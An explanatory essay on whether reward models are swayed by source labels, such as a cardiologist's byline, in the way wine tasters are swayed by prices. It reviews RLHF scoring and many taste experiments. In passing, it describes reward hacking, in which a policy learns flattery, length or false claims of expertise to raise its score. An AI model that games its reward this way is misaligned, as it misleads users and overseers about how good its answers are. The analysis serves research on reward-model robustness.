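# Wine prices and source labels: whether reward models judge the label instead of the answer

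## Reward models, source labels and the wine-price question

People's ratings of a wine can depend on what they think it costs. Caltech describes an experiment in which 20 volunteers liked one wine better when told it cost $90 a bottle than when told it cost $10. The resulting paper, *Marketing actions can modulate neural representations of experienced pleasantness* (2008), reports that higher stated prices also raised activity in a brain area that many researchers link to pleasure.

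A written answer can carry a label too. The line above it may name a cardiologist, a student or an AI system as the author, while the answer stays the same. Companies that train chatbots use reward models, which are learned scorers, to grade the chatbots' attempts because there are too many for human graders. If a price can sway a human taster, will a name sway a reward model? Unlike the taster, a reward model doesn't taste or enjoy anything. Its response to a name depends on how developers build it and what text they feed into it.

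### From preference judgements to a score

Developers train reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the method to problems where people know what they like but cannot specify it.

People can compare responses. In a preference judgement, a rater reads a prompt and two responses to it and picks the better one. For example, a user might ask, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" One response warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some of the medicines that lower it, and suggests asking a pharmacist. The other cheerfully says yes. Most raters would presumably pick the warning.

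Some interfaces also ask how strongly the rater prefers one response. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so raters could not declare a tie, but Lambert notes that the company still reduced each rating to a choice between the two responses before training. That choice is only relative, because the rater picks one response even if both are wrong. Preference judgements can also come from language models and automatic checks of correctness, according to *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025).

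A reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model. Developers feed it the prompt and one response as a single stream of tokens, or word fragments. The network turns the stream into a long list of numbers, and a small added layer, the reward head, turns that list into a single score. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) writes the two steps as h = f(x, y) and r = g(h), where x is the prompt, y is the response, h is the list and r is the score. The standard design has no separate input for the answer itself, so anything in the stream can affect h and therefore the score.

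Training then needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, and sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the warning about ibuprofen scores 1.2 and the cheerful yes scores 0.7. The gap is 0.5, so the predicted chance that a rater chooses the warning is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)) ≈ 1 / 1.607, or about 62%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

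Training moves these predictions towards the choices that raters made. For each pair, the penalty, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.47 if the rater picked the warning and 0.97 if the rater picked the yes. The rater's reason for the choice is not part of the calculation. An algorithm adjusts the network's weights in small steps to lower the average loss over the whole collection.

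The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score would change no prediction, and a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself. The two responses in a training pair also answer the same prompt, so the loss doesn't stop the model from giving generally higher scores under one prompt than under another.

### What developers do with the score

The simplest use of a reward model is to pick the best of several responses. Malik and colleagues generated 16 candidates for each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and counted the highest-scoring one as the system's answer. They repeated this with 113 reward models.

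Researchers can also use the score to train another model, called the policy. The policy responds to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. This repeats for thousands of batches or more, with a penalty for drifting too far from a frozen copy of the original policy.

A quirk in the reward model can do more damage in training than in selection. Picking the best of 16 responses can only favour text that already exists, but training changes the policy to raise its score, so a phrase that earns an extra half point will become more common. This is called reward hacking, and Yang and colleagues describe it happening with length and with flattery of the user.

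### Language-model judges

A developer can also skip the special training and ask a general language model which response is better. A model used this way is called a language-model judge. Lambert reprints the judge's prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chatbots. Its designers told the judge to be impartial and to ignore the order and length of the responses. They also included the line "Do not favor certain names of the assistants", so they evidently thought a name might matter.

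A standard trained reward model has no such line to follow. Its behaviour comes from its weights, and it scores each response alone. A judge often sees both responses and can write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls trained scorers "discriminative judges" and models that write verdicts "generative judges", and reports results for each separately. Other researchers call a judge a "generative reward model", so findings about judges can easily be mistaken for findings about trained reward models. For example, *The human-authorship halo* (2025), an experiment on stated authorship, used 14 AI models as judges of writing by 14 AI models.

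Trained reward models are still competitive with language models used as judges. When Malik and colleagues published their benchmark in 2025, a reward model with 8 billion parameters had the highest average score, 84.1, compared with 79.5 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge. In the November 2026 edition of the textbook, Lambert still ranks judges below reward models on such tests.

### Source labels and surface features

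The same ibuprofen warning could carry the byline "Answer by a consultant cardiologist" or "Answer by a first-year medical student". If a reward model gives the cardiologist's copy 1.2 and the student's copy 0.7, the label effect is 0.5. The formula turns this into a prediction that raters would choose the cardiologist's copy 62% of the time, although the two answers are identical. An effect of that size could also reverse a ranking. If the student had written a better answer, worth 0.3 more on its text alone, and the two effects added up, the cardiologist's answer would still score 0.2 higher.

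The byline is a source label, a statement of where a text comes from that can be changed without changing the text. Much of the research on the weaknesses of reward models concerns surface features, which are properties of the text itself. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, study five of them: length, paragraph breaks, overlap with the words of the question, exclamation marks and bold type. They give an example with two answers to why leaves change colour in autumn, a short, plain one that is correct and a long one that opens with "Sure!", puts its key phrases in bold and invents an "autumn hormone". A reward model named FsfairX scored the wrong answer −3.0312 and the correct one −3.0468. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap of about 0.016 is a predicted preference of 50.4% for the wrong answer, barely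 above chance. But a system that picks the best of several responses takes the highest score however small the gap, so here it would have picked the wrong answer.

Anyone who has the text can count its words and exclamation marks, but counting can't show whether a cardiologist wrote it. A source label adds a claim, which may be true or false. A true label may deserve some weight, since a cardiologist is more likely than a first-year student to be right about heart medicines. Bold type has no comparable link to the truth. Zhou and colleagues reserve the word "bias" for sensitivity to things that are irrelevant to the task. Sensitivity to exclamation marks plainly fits that definition, but anyone who calls sensitivity to a byline a bias has to argue that the byline is irrelevant.

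Some cases fall near the border between source labels and surface features. To test whether judges give credit for citations, Zhou and colleagues use an answer that cites a made-up book, the *Principles of Numeric Hierarchy*, to support the claim that 0.11 is greater than 0.9. They class citations with length and formatting because a citation identifies the source of a claim in the answer but not who wrote the answer. A byline placed inside the response also changes a surface feature, since it makes the response longer.

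### Where a source label can sit

A source label can appear in the prompt, in metadata attached to a response, or in the response itself. Its location determines who controls it and whether it can change a ranking.

Two experiments on general language models provide examples of labels in the prompt. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) presents a model with the same answer under a line attributing it to that model, under a line attributing it to another assistant, or with no author. It compares only prompts that are byte-for-byte identical once the attribution line is removed. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) puts four prefixes in front of identical medical text, including "A senior radiologist's note:" and "A medical student's note:". These two nearly match the bylines on the ibuprofen answer.

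Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model's preference between two responses depends only on the difference between their scores. If the prompt attributes every candidate response to a cardiologist and this raises every score by 0.5, the differences and the ranking stay the same. Even a large shift in raw scores may therefore have no practical effect. A label changes which response wins only if it differs between candidates or raises some scores more than others.

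Metadata are the fields that a database or website stores with a response, such as its author, an institution or the name of the AI model that produced it. A reward model of the kind described above takes in text, so a field can directly affect the score only if the developer's software includes it in that text. This is true even if the raters saw the field when they made their choices.

The label can also be part of the answer, as in "As a cardiologist, I would avoid ibuprofen with these tablets." Zhou and colleagues tested seven trained reward models on such labels by placing statements like "I am a woman" at the start of the better of two responses. They did not test these models on cues from outside the responses, such as a claim that 90% of people favour one of the two, and marked those tests as not applicable. The response is the only place where the policy itself writes the label.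 An AI system that has never treated a patient can still write "as a cardiologist", and if those words raise the score, training will reinforce them.

Kawada and Kellis (2026) describe this problem in general terms in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*. The paper is about how language models use evidence from tools and users, but its distinctions also apply to reward models. Claimed provenance is what a text says about its own origin. Role-based provenance is a message's position in the conversation format, for instance as the output of a tool. Authenticated provenance requires a check outside the text, such as a cryptographic tag that only the true source can produce. If a model gives extra weight to a claimed origin, anyone who can write text in its input can get that weight by making the claim. A hospital might verify that a cardiologist wrote the ibuprofen answer and store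 this as metadata. But once software copies "Answer by a consultant cardiologist" into the input, the verified byline consists of the same tokens as a false one. The reward model can't tell them apart unless the software reserves a position for the verified byline where no response can appear.

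## What the wine experiments found

Experimenters can change the price on a bottle without changing the wine. Wine researchers compare three conditions: blind, where tasters see no price; open, where they see the true price; and reversed, where they see a false one. If the same wine gets different ratings in different conditions, the difference is a label effect. The ratings usually measure experienced pleasantness, which is how pleasant a person finds the taste at the time of tasting.

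### Three wines presented as five

In the 2008 experiment, people tasted wine while lying in a brain scanner. Hilke Plassmann, John O'Doherty, Baba Shiv and Antonio Rangel told them that the study was about how sampling time affects flavour. The researchers presented three Cabernet Sauvignons as five different wines, priced at $5, $10, $35, $45 and $90 a bottle. According to Stanford's *Price tag can change the way people experience wine, study shows* (2008), they served the $5 wine once at its true price and once as a $45 wine, and the $90 wine once at its true price and once as a $10 wine. The third wine appeared only at its true price of $35, as a distraction.

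The tasters had to lie still in a scanner, so a pump fed each sip into their mouths. The wines came in random order with a tasteless rinse between them, and the researchers asked the tasters to concentrate on the flavour and how much they enjoyed it. The tasters said they could taste five different wines.

NEJM Clinician's *or, at least, wines by their price tags* reports that tasters rated the same wine as more pleasant when its stated price was higher. The Economist's *Hitting the spot* (2008) reports that the $90 wine scored less than half as well when tasters thought it cost $10. Caltech adds that tasters liked the cheapest wine, a $5 bottle labelled $45, better than the $35 one.

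The tasters also rated how intense each wine tasted, and *Price information influences the subjective experience of wine* (Werner, Birkhaeuer and colleagues, 2021) reports that the price made no difference to these ratings. This is some evidence that the tasters weren't just giving higher numbers to more expensive wines. It isn't conclusive, because people may expect an expensive wine to taste better without expecting it to taste more intense.

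Accounts of the experiment differ on who took part. Stanford describes 11 male graduate students, while Caltech, NEJM Clinician and The Economist all report 20 people, a small sample either way. The index entry for *Marketing actions can modulate neural representations of experienced pleasantness* lists both men and women, which is also hard to reconcile with Stanford's version.

The same people later tasted the wines again without prices, and the accounts of this session don't quite match either. Caltech says the tasters now rated the cheapest wine highest. Werner and colleagues say the tasters' ratings had no association with the retail price. The Economist says the tasters rated the three wines differently but gave the same wine similar ratings when they tasted it twice. This last detail matters most for the label effect, because similar ratings without prices would make the stated prices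 the likely cause of the gap in the scanner.

### How much people like expensive wine without the price

A blind session with 20 people is too small to settle whether expensive wine tastes better. *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) used 6,175 ratings of 523 wines by 506 people, from 17 tastings in the United States. The bottles cost between $1.65 and $150. Neither the person pouring nor the person tasting knew anything about a wine except its colour. Tasters rated each wine bad, okay, good or great, which the researchers scored from 1 to 4.

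They then fitted a straight line that relates the score to the natural logarithm of the price:

rating = β₀ + β₁ × ln(price)

The logarithm makes a price increase from $5 to $10 count as much as one from $50 to $100. For tasters with no wine training, β₁ was −0.048. A tenfold rise in price adds about 2.3 to the logarithm, so the model predicts a rating 0.11 lower (2.3 × 0.048), or about four points on a 100-point scale. For the 12% of tasters with some training, the same rise predicts a rating about seven points higher, although the evidence is weak (p = 0.095).

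Both effects are small compared with the differences between tasters and between wines. Price accounted for at most about 0.5% of the variation in ratings, even with trained and untrained tasters modeled separately. The negative link for untrained tasters became stronger when Goldstein and colleagues dropped the cheapest 10% and the most expensive 10% of the wines, so a few very cheap or very expensive wines did not produce it. The tasters were volunteers, and the researchers suspect that highly educated people and people in the food and wine trades were over-represented.

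Nobody in these tastings saw a price, so the tastings can't show a label effect. But if untrained drinkers don't enjoy expensive wine more when they taste it blind, then a preference that appears when they see the price probably doesn't come from the wine.

Many drinkers also have trouble telling wines apart. Goldstein and colleagues describe a test in which Roman Weil filled three glasses from two bottles of the same wine, one from a good vintage and one from a bad one. Tasters picked out the odd glass 41% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Those who picked correctly were about as likely to prefer the bad vintage as the good one.

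### Pleasure or a report of pleasure

Someone who sees "$90" on a screen may give a high rating out of politeness, or to avoid looking unable to appreciate good wine. The 2008 study therefore also used functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood flow that accompany brain activity. The medial orbitofrontal cortex, a pleasure-related area behind the forehead, became more active at higher stated prices.

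The researchers drew different conclusions from this. Shiv told Stanford that price "can actually affect real quality", and The Economist's summary likewise said that people really do enjoy expensive things more. Rangel was more careful, telling Caltech that the increase in activity was "the only hard finding of the paper". Rangel found it hard to believe that the experience itself had not changed, but said the team had no hard evidence that it had.

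Rangel's version is the one the data support. To infer pleasure from activity in a brain area, a researcher has to assume that the activity reflects pleasure in this setting and not, for example, an expectation of it. The tasters saw the price and tasted the wine together, so the expectation and the experience are hard to separate.

Plassmann tested this again with Schmidt, Skvortsova and colleagues in *How context alters value* (2017). They gave tasters in Bonn three wines that all cost €12, but told them that each sip came from a bottle costing €3, €6 or €18. Each person rated 108 sips of 1.25 millilitres on a nine-point scale. For half of the sips, they also had to pay a tenth of the stated bottle price out of money they had earned in an earlier task. Paying made no difference to the ratings, but the average rose from 4.19 at a stated price of €3 to 5.21 at €18. That gap is more than five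 times its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by chance between samples, so luck is a very poor explanation for it.

The team then asked whether brain activity carried the effect from the price to the rating. This is called mediation analysis, and it uses three equations:

rating = c × price + error

activity = a × price + error

rating = b × activity + c′ × price + error

The number c is the total effect of price on the rating. The number a is the effect of price on activity in some part of the brain, and b is the link between that activity and the rating at a given price. The number c′ is the price effect that remains after accounting for the activity. For a single person, a × b = c − c′. The remaining effect c′ should be close to zero if price affects the rating entirely through that activity, and equal to c if none of the effect goes through it.

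The result was partial mediation. Activity in three brain areas accounted for part of the price effect, but the direct effect of price remained significant. The areas were the ventral striatum, which responds to rewards; the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which includes the area from the 2008 experiment; and the anterior prefrontal cortex.

The brain result is less certain than the ratings. Schmidt and colleagues recruited 54 people and excluded 24 under rules set in advance, 17 of them for moving their heads too much, which left only 30. The three brain areas passed a statistical test limited to regions the team had chosen beforehand, but none passed the stricter test that corrects for searching the whole brain. The team also manipulated only the prices, not the brain activity, so something else that a high price causes, such as closer attention to the sip, could raise both the activity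 and the rating.

### Tests outside the scanner

The price can influence tasters unusually easily in a scanner, because they lie still, get a tiny sip through a tube and have little to judge the wine by except the price on the screen. Werner and colleagues wanted to test people drinking from glasses in a noisy room, so they set up a stand at a public open night at the University of Basel.

The 140 visitors each tasted six small glasses of wine, two from each of three Italian reds that cost 10, 32 and 65 Swiss francs. One glass of each wine had no price, and the other had a price. The 32-franc wine was always shown with its true price. The 10-franc wine was shown with either its true price or 40 francs, four times as much, and the 65-franc wine with either its true price or 16 francs, about a quarter. A computer assigned the prices at random. The visitors rated pleasantness and intensity from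 1 to 6.

The cheap wine averaged 2.53 at its true price and 3.04 at 40 francs. Werner and colleagues report this difference as significant (p = 0.02), using a one-sided test, which counts only a change in the predicted direction. A two-sided test of the same data gives about 0.047, just under the usual limit of 0.05. The researchers had predicted the direction in advance, so the one-sided test is defensible. But they acknowledge that they ran many tests without correcting for the number, and a result this close to the limit would not remain significant after much correction.

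The expensive wine's rating fell from 2.60 to 2.36 when its stated price dropped to 16 francs, which was not significant even on a one-sided test (p = 0.18). A better test is whether the ratings of both wines moved with their false prices, up for one and down for the other. That gave p = 0.03 on a two-sided test, which is the best evidence in the experiment that stated prices affected ratings.

The stated price didn't affect intensity ratings, as in 2008. The ratings did rise with the real price, averaging 2.73, 3.22 and 3.72 in the blind glasses from the cheapest wine to the most expensive. So these visitors could taste a difference between the wines, but they didn't like the expensive ones more. Blind pleasantness ratings averaged 2.53, 2.68 and 2.36 in the same order.

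When people saw the true prices, their average pleasantness ratings were 2.60 for the 65-franc wine and 2.53 for the 10-franc wine. A strong label effect should have produced a clearer difference. Compared with the blind glasses, the expensive wine gained only about a quarter of a point on the cheap one. Werner and colleagues suggest that the smells, colours and noise of the event drew people's attention away from the price, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

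Masset and Raub (2023), in *The impact of wine tasters' expectations on wine quality ratings and willingness-to-pay*, also used identical wines, in three tastings with between 24 and 34 students at a hospitality school. In one tasting, the students drank the same red wine three times, poured first from a decanter with no label, then from the bottle of a €40 Ghemme, and finally from the bottle of a €150 Barolo. They rated it much higher from either bottle than from the decanter, but only slightly higher from the Barolo bottle than from the Ghemme bottle.

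A famous bottle indicates a region and a producer as well as a price. The order of the tasting is another difficulty, because the decanter always came first. In an earlier tasting, Masset and Raub had poured three wines blind, told the students a wine critic's scores for them, and then poured two of them again without saying so. The average ratings rose from 76 to 87 out of 100 for one wine and from 71 to 84 for the other, although neither glass had a label. Masset and Raub attribute the rise to expectations. But no group tasted the wines again without hearing the critic's scores, so the rise could also have come from ratings drifting upwards during the session. The same drift could account for part of the difference between the decanter and the bottles.

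Their remaining experiment tested price more directly, and the effect was weak. Half of the students received false information about which of two wines was which. When the information was a critic's score, they preferred the wine they believed had 96 points to the one they believed had 90. When it was a price, 70 francs against 50, they rated the supposedly more expensive wine lower, though they would have paid slightly more for it.

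It is unclear whether knowing about wine protects people from the effect. Rangel repeated the 2008 experiment with members of a Stanford wine club and got similar results, according to The Economist, which gives no figures. Shiv expected enthusiasts to be more affected than others because they care more about wine. In two of Masset and Raub's experiments, students who considered themselves good tasters seemed to adjust their ratings more, but in the experiment with false information they kept more firmly to their preference for the better wine. Schmidt and colleagues excluded wine experts from their study.

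### Whether high prices help or low prices hurt

An experiment that compares only a high price with a low one can't show which price changed the ratings. A blind rating of the same wine provides a baseline. Schmidt et al. and Werner et al. both collected blind ratings, but got opposite results.

| Wine | Low price compared with blind | High price compared with blind |
|---|---|---|
| €12 wines, Schmidt and colleagues, nine-point scale | −0.83 at €3 | +0.18 at €18 |
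| 10-franc wine, Werner and colleagues, scale from 1 to 6 | 0.00 at 10 francs (true price) | +0.51 at 40 francs |
| 65-franc wine, Werner and colleagues, scale from 1 to 6 | 0.00 at 16 francs | +0.24 at 65 francs (true price) |

In Bonn the average blind rating was 5.03, close to the rating at €18 and well above the rating at €3. Schmidt and colleagues concluded that low prices had made the wine less pleasant and that high prices had had little effect. In Basel the average ratings at low prices were the same as the blind averages, and only high prices changed the ratings.

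The evidence for both patterns is weaker than it looks. Schmidt and colleagues support their conclusion with a test that compares the change in rating at €3 with the change at €18. Both changes start from the same blind rating, which cancels out when one is subtracted from the other, so the test shows again that people preferred the wine at €18 to the wine at €3, but not that the fall was larger than the rise. The fall was larger by 0.65 points, but the published standard errors imply a standard error of about 0.55 for that difference, so chance could easily have produced it.

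The blind tasting in Bonn also took place a week later and outside the scanner, with larger sips and a differently worded question. If people enjoy wine more at a table than through a tube, the blind average is too high a baseline, and low prices will appear to reduce ratings more than they did. The false prices were also unevenly spaced around the true price of €12, since €3 is a quarter of it and €18 is only one and a half times as much.

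The Basel result has a similar weakness. Werner and colleagues say that raising the price changed ratings and lowering it did not, but in a sample of this size, the 0.51 rise in ratings and the 0.24 fall are not reliably different in size. If the rise had clearly outweighed the fall, false prices would have changed the average rating across the two wines, and their own test found no such change (p = 0.42).

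Other work suggests that low prices lower ratings more than high prices raise them. *Half-Blind Tasting* (2020), a pilot study by Masset and Raub that avoids lying to tasters, found that presenting a wine as cheap changed ratings more than presenting it as expensive. Masset and Raub also cite an experiment by Mastrobuoni, Peracchi and Tetenov in which raising the price from low to medium improved ratings, but raising it from medium to high had no significant effect. That would also fit the small difference between Masset and Raub's own €40 and €150 bottles. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, an account of an EU-funded project on price promotions, reports that price cuts lowered the quality people experienced for at least 14 days and that price increases raised it. It gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it can't show which effect is larger.

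The effect of a price may depend on what people assume when they see none. Visitors who get free wine at a university stand may assume it is cheap, so a high price would surprise them but a low one would not. People who have signed up for a scientific wine tasting may assume the wine is decent, so a price of €3 would surprise them. Neither team asked its tasters what they thought the wines cost when no price was shown, so this remains a guess.

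### How large and how reliable the effect is

A price can affect a rating by first changing what a person expects, which then changes the experience, or at least the report of it. The evidence is much better for the first step than for the second.

The largest test of both steps is a set of six studies published in 2023, with 2,842 participants, about 15 times as many as in the 2008, Bonn and Basel experiments combined. The participants were students at an international Dutch university and Americans recruited online. In all six studies, people who saw a higher price expected the product to be better and expected to like it more. Once they had tried it, the price had no consistent effect on how good they thought it was or how much they liked it.

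These studies count against the general claim that a higher price makes things more pleasant, and they show that an effect on expectations is poor evidence of an effect on experience. They don't refute the wine experiments, because they deliberately included products that earlier researchers had seldom used. Wine may be a special case because its quality is hard to judge and its prices vary enormously, so drinkers may rely on price more than they would with other products. The effect was also inconsistent across the six, rather than absent from all of them.

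The estimated effects of price on wine ratings are modest. In Bonn, the gap between ratings at €3 and €18 was about 13% of the rating scale's range. In Basel, the false high price shifted ratings of the cheap wine by about 10% of the range, and the false low price shifted ratings of the expensive wine by about 5%. Basel ratings varied greatly from person to person. If they followed a bell curve, a random visitor who drank the cheap wine falsely priced at 40 francs would have rated it higher than a random visitor who drank it at 10 francs about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. That estimate is imprecise, because the data are compatible with anything from almost no increase in rating to a full point.

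The reported effects also shrink as the samples grow. In the experiment with 20 people, the rating of a $90 wine fell by more than half. The one with 30 people found a gap of 13% of the scale, the one with 140 found 5% to 10%, and the six studies with thousands of people found no consistent effect. This pattern is common when small studies exaggerate an effect, because a small study reaches statistical significance only if its estimate happens to be large. But the two smallest experiments also took place in scanners, where people had the fewest cues other than price, so part of the decline may reflect a real difference.

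The Bonn experiment's result is the most secure, because each of its 30 tasters rated the same wines at every price dozens of times. It shows that stated prices can change pleasantness ratings when people taste very small amounts while seeing a price and have little other information. It gives much less reason to expect an effect on a particular glass of wine at a party, where the Basel experiment suggests a shift of at most about half a point on a six-point scale.

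## When using a price as evidence of quality is a mistake

A label effect shows that a price changed a rating, but not that the taster made a mistake. Someone who rates a wine higher because it costs $90 may be fooling themselves, or may be treating the price as a reasonable clue to quality. Similarly, a reward model that gives an answer a higher score because it has a cardiologist's byline may be making an error, or may be using the byline as reasonable evidence of quality.

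### Experience, report and inference

A high price could raise a rating by making the wine taste better to the taster. It could also lead a taster who enjoys the wine no more than before to give a higher number out of politeness. Or the taster could notice nothing special but infer that a $90 wine must be good. All three can happen at once, and a single rating doesn't show how much each contributed.

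Researchers can distinguish enjoyment, perceived quality and willingness to pay by asking about each separately. Masset and Raub's students would have paid slightly more for a supposedly expensive wine even though they rated it lower. They seem to have inferred that it was worth more money without enjoying it more. *Nutrition claims influence expectations about food attributes* reports an experiment in which claims such as "protein-rich" changed what people expected but not how pleasant they found the taste. The claims also reduced activity in reward-related brain areas even though pleasantness stayed the same, which is another reason not to infer pleasure directly from a brain scan.

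If a price changes only what people report, it shouldn't affect a measure that politeness can't influence, such as how many puzzles they solve. *The Quality of Price as a Quality Cue* (Rao, 2005) discusses experiments by Shiv, Carmon and Ariely on a product meant to sharpen the mind. People who took it at a lower price solved fewer puzzles than people who took the identical product at a higher price, so the price apparently changed how people performed. The gap disappeared when the experimenters subtly alerted people to the possible influence of price. Because the experiments measured performance and not pleasure, they don't show that a price can change how something tastes.

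### Before or after the first sip

Another test is to vary when tasters get the information. *The Effects of Expectations on Perception* (Williams, 2007) describes the usual design, in which one group gets the information before tasting, another gets it after tasting but before giving an opinion, and a third gets none. Information given after the tasting can't change the tasting itself. It can still change what tasters report, and it can also change what they infer about the wine, because a price is equally good evidence whenever it arrives. If only early information has an effect, that effect must have occurred during the tasting.

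Lee, Frederick and Ariely (2006), in *Try it, you'll like it*, ran this test with beer. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Strange Brew*, they recruited nearly 400 customers at two pubs in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Each customer tried an ordinary beer and "MIT brew", which was the same beer with a few drops of balsamic vinegar. Most of those who weren't told about the vinegar preferred MIT brew. Those told before tasting were significantly less likely to prefer it, while those told afterwards chose much as if they hadn't been told. In two of the three experiments, customers chose a full glass to drink, so an insincere answer would have left them with the beer they liked less.

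Williams points out other possible explanations. The name "MIT brew" may sound promising to someone who doesn't know what is in it, particularly next to Budweiser. People who expect a nasty drink may also swallow it quickly to avoid the flavour, in which case the information would have changed how they drank and how much attention they paid, not how the same mouthful tasted.

Williams then ran a similar experiment at a free lemonade stand, using regular and slightly diluted lemonade and giving both the same plain name. Of the people who got no information, 50% preferred the diluted lemonade, compared with 54% of those who heard about the water before tasting and 60% of those who heard afterwards. None of these differences was significant, but with only about 25 people in each group, the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so the experiment could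 easily have missed a large effect. Also, extra water in lemonade isn't clearly bad news on a hot day, unlike vinegar in beer.

In *When Does the Price Affect the Taste?* (2011), Johan Almenberg and Anna Dreber tested whether it matters when people learn a wine's price, using 266 tasters. Women who learned before tasting that a wine cost $40 rated it about 11.5 points higher out of 100. Men's ratings didn't rise significantly, and neither did the ratings of people who learned the price afterwards. The effect of timing matches the beer experiment. The difference between women and men is less certain, because finding a significant effect in only one group doesn't show that the groups differ. Splitting 266 people by condition and sex also leaves few people in each comparison.

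Critics' scores produced a similar pattern. Scientific American's *Grape Expectations* describes an experiment in which 136 people tasted a wine that the critic Robert Parker had given 92 points. Some heard the true score and others heard a false score of 72. Those who heard 92 before tasting rated the wine higher than those who heard 72, but the scores made no significant difference to the ratings of people who heard them after tasting. A critic's score is still evidence about a wine after someone has tasted it, so the people who heard it late either didn't combine it with their own judgment or thought the question was about how much they enjoyed the wine.

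Information people receive after first tasting a product can still influence whether they plan to buy it. In *A taste of things to come*, Banovic, Arvola and colleagues (2022) gave 643 people in four countries pasta, bread and biscuits with added oat protein. Nutrition information generally made people more willing to buy the products, and it had a larger effect when they received it before the first tasting. Receiving it early also reduced the drop in taste ratings that the other groups showed after tasting.

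Most of these results are better explained by a change during the tasting than by a change only in what people report. They don't show whether the flavour seemed different or people paid a different kind of attention to it. Williams thinks this may be the hardest problem for such experiments, because nobody has a good way to control how much attention a person pays to a sip.

### How a price can improve a noisy judgement

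Rangel suggested why a price might affect the experience itself. In Caltech's account, the brain registers pleasure because this helps people learn what to repeat and what to avoid, so it needs a good measure of how pleasant something is. But the brain is noisy, and other information can make the measure more accurate. If a person is very sure that expensive wine is good, it makes sense for the brain to include that belief in the measure. On this view, experience and inference are compatible explanations, because the brain makes the inference during the tasting and the taster feels the result as pleasure.

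A standard formula shows how much the price should count:

estimate = (t × s + n × m) / (t + n)

Here s is the taste signal, meaning how good the wine seems from taste alone, and m is the average quality the taster expects at that price. The variance of quality among wines at that price is t, and n is the variance of the tasting noise, or how much the taste signal would vary if the same person tasted the same wine repeatedly. *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (Aigner and Cain, 1977) uses an equivalent formula for an employer who estimates a worker's skill from a test score and the average skill of the worker's group.

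Suppose a wine tastes like a 5, and t and n are both 1. If wines at the stated price average 6, the estimate is (1 × 5 + 1 × 6) / 2 = 5.5. If they average 4, the estimate is 4.5. The price should change a more reliable taster's estimate less. With n = 0.25, the estimate is (1 × 5 + 0.25 × 6) / 1.25 = 5.2 at the high price and 4.8 at the low one. A taster with no noise should ignore the price.

The variation among wines, t, multiplies the taste signal because a taster should rely more on taste when wines at the same price differ widely. If $90 wines range from dreadful to superb, the price is little help in judging any one of them. The taster can rely almost entirely on price when wines at that price are all nearly the same.

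If quality and noise are independent and both follow bell curves, this estimate has the smallest possible average squared error, t × n / (t + n). When t and n are both 1, the error is 0.5, half the error from relying on taste alone.

This taster uses the evidence as well as possible and still rates the same wine 5.5 at one price and 4.5 at another. Good reasoning would therefore produce a label effect when tasting is noisy and price is informative. To show that a taster made a mistake, a researcher has to show that the taster gave the price too much weight, or should have given it none.

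The formula doesn't cover every effect of a price. In the formula, a higher m raises the estimate whenever there is any noise, but Gneezy, Gneezy and Lauga found that a high price lowered people's ratings of a poor wine. The tasters may have been disappointed, or they may have judged whether the wine was worth the money. *Hedonic contrast under misleading labels*, an experiment with sweet and salty foods, found a small difference in the same direction. In one part of the experiment, pleasantness after tasting averaged 2.51 under a misleading label and 2.95 under a neutral one. People had expected 6.71 and 4.78, respectively, so the much larger fall under the misleading label mostly reflects higher expectations rather than lower ratings after tasting.

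### When the believed link is false

Using a price as evidence of quality is a mistake if the taster is wrong about how well price predicts quality. Rao cites a correlation of 0.27 between price and measured quality across consumer products, so price accounts for only about 7% of the variation in quality. In some categories, such as hot-air popcorn makers, more expensive products were sometimes worse.

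Mastrobuoni, Peracchi and Tetenov (2014), in *Price as a signal of product quality*, checked whether drinkers' use of prices matched the market. In the tastings they analysed, 183 people in north-eastern Italy compared four wines at a time, each with a made-up price of €3, €5 or €8. The tasters said which wine they preferred and which they would buy. Buying also depends on what a wine costs, so the stated preference is better evidence of how tasters used price as a sign of quality.

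The results fit the same sigmoid formula that turns reward-model scores into predicted choices. The fitted formula predicts that 68% of tasters would prefer a €5 wine to an otherwise identical €3 wine, but that tasters would split almost evenly between €8 and €5 wines. An Italian consumer association's ratings of 1,950 wines followed a similar pattern. Wines at about €5 averaged 2.5 points more out of 100 than wines at about €3, but wines at about €8 averaged only 0.3 points more than those at €5.

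Mastrobuoni and colleagues conclude that the tasters used prices rationally. The match in shape supports this conclusion, but it doesn't show that the tasters weighted price correctly. Even between €3 and €5, price accounted for only about 1% of the variation in the association's ratings. Yet the step from €3 to €5 influenced preferences more than the step from low to high expert-judged quality. The quality step gives a predicted preference of only 62%.

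On the model's scale, the price step had about 1.6 times the effect of the quality step. If the two steps involved equal differences in real quality, that ratio would be right under the formula for tasters whose noise variance was 1.6 times the variance of quality. If the experts' low and high wines were five times further apart in quality than the average €3 and €5 wines, the noise variance would have to be nearly eight times the variance of quality. So the tasters may have responded in the right direction but too strongly.

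Differences between age groups fit the formula better. Tasters aged 40 and over clearly preferred the wines that experts rated highly, while younger tasters barely noticed the difference. Both groups responded strongly to the step from €3 to €5. Relative to the wine itself, price therefore mattered much more to the younger group, as it should under the formula for people with noisier palates.

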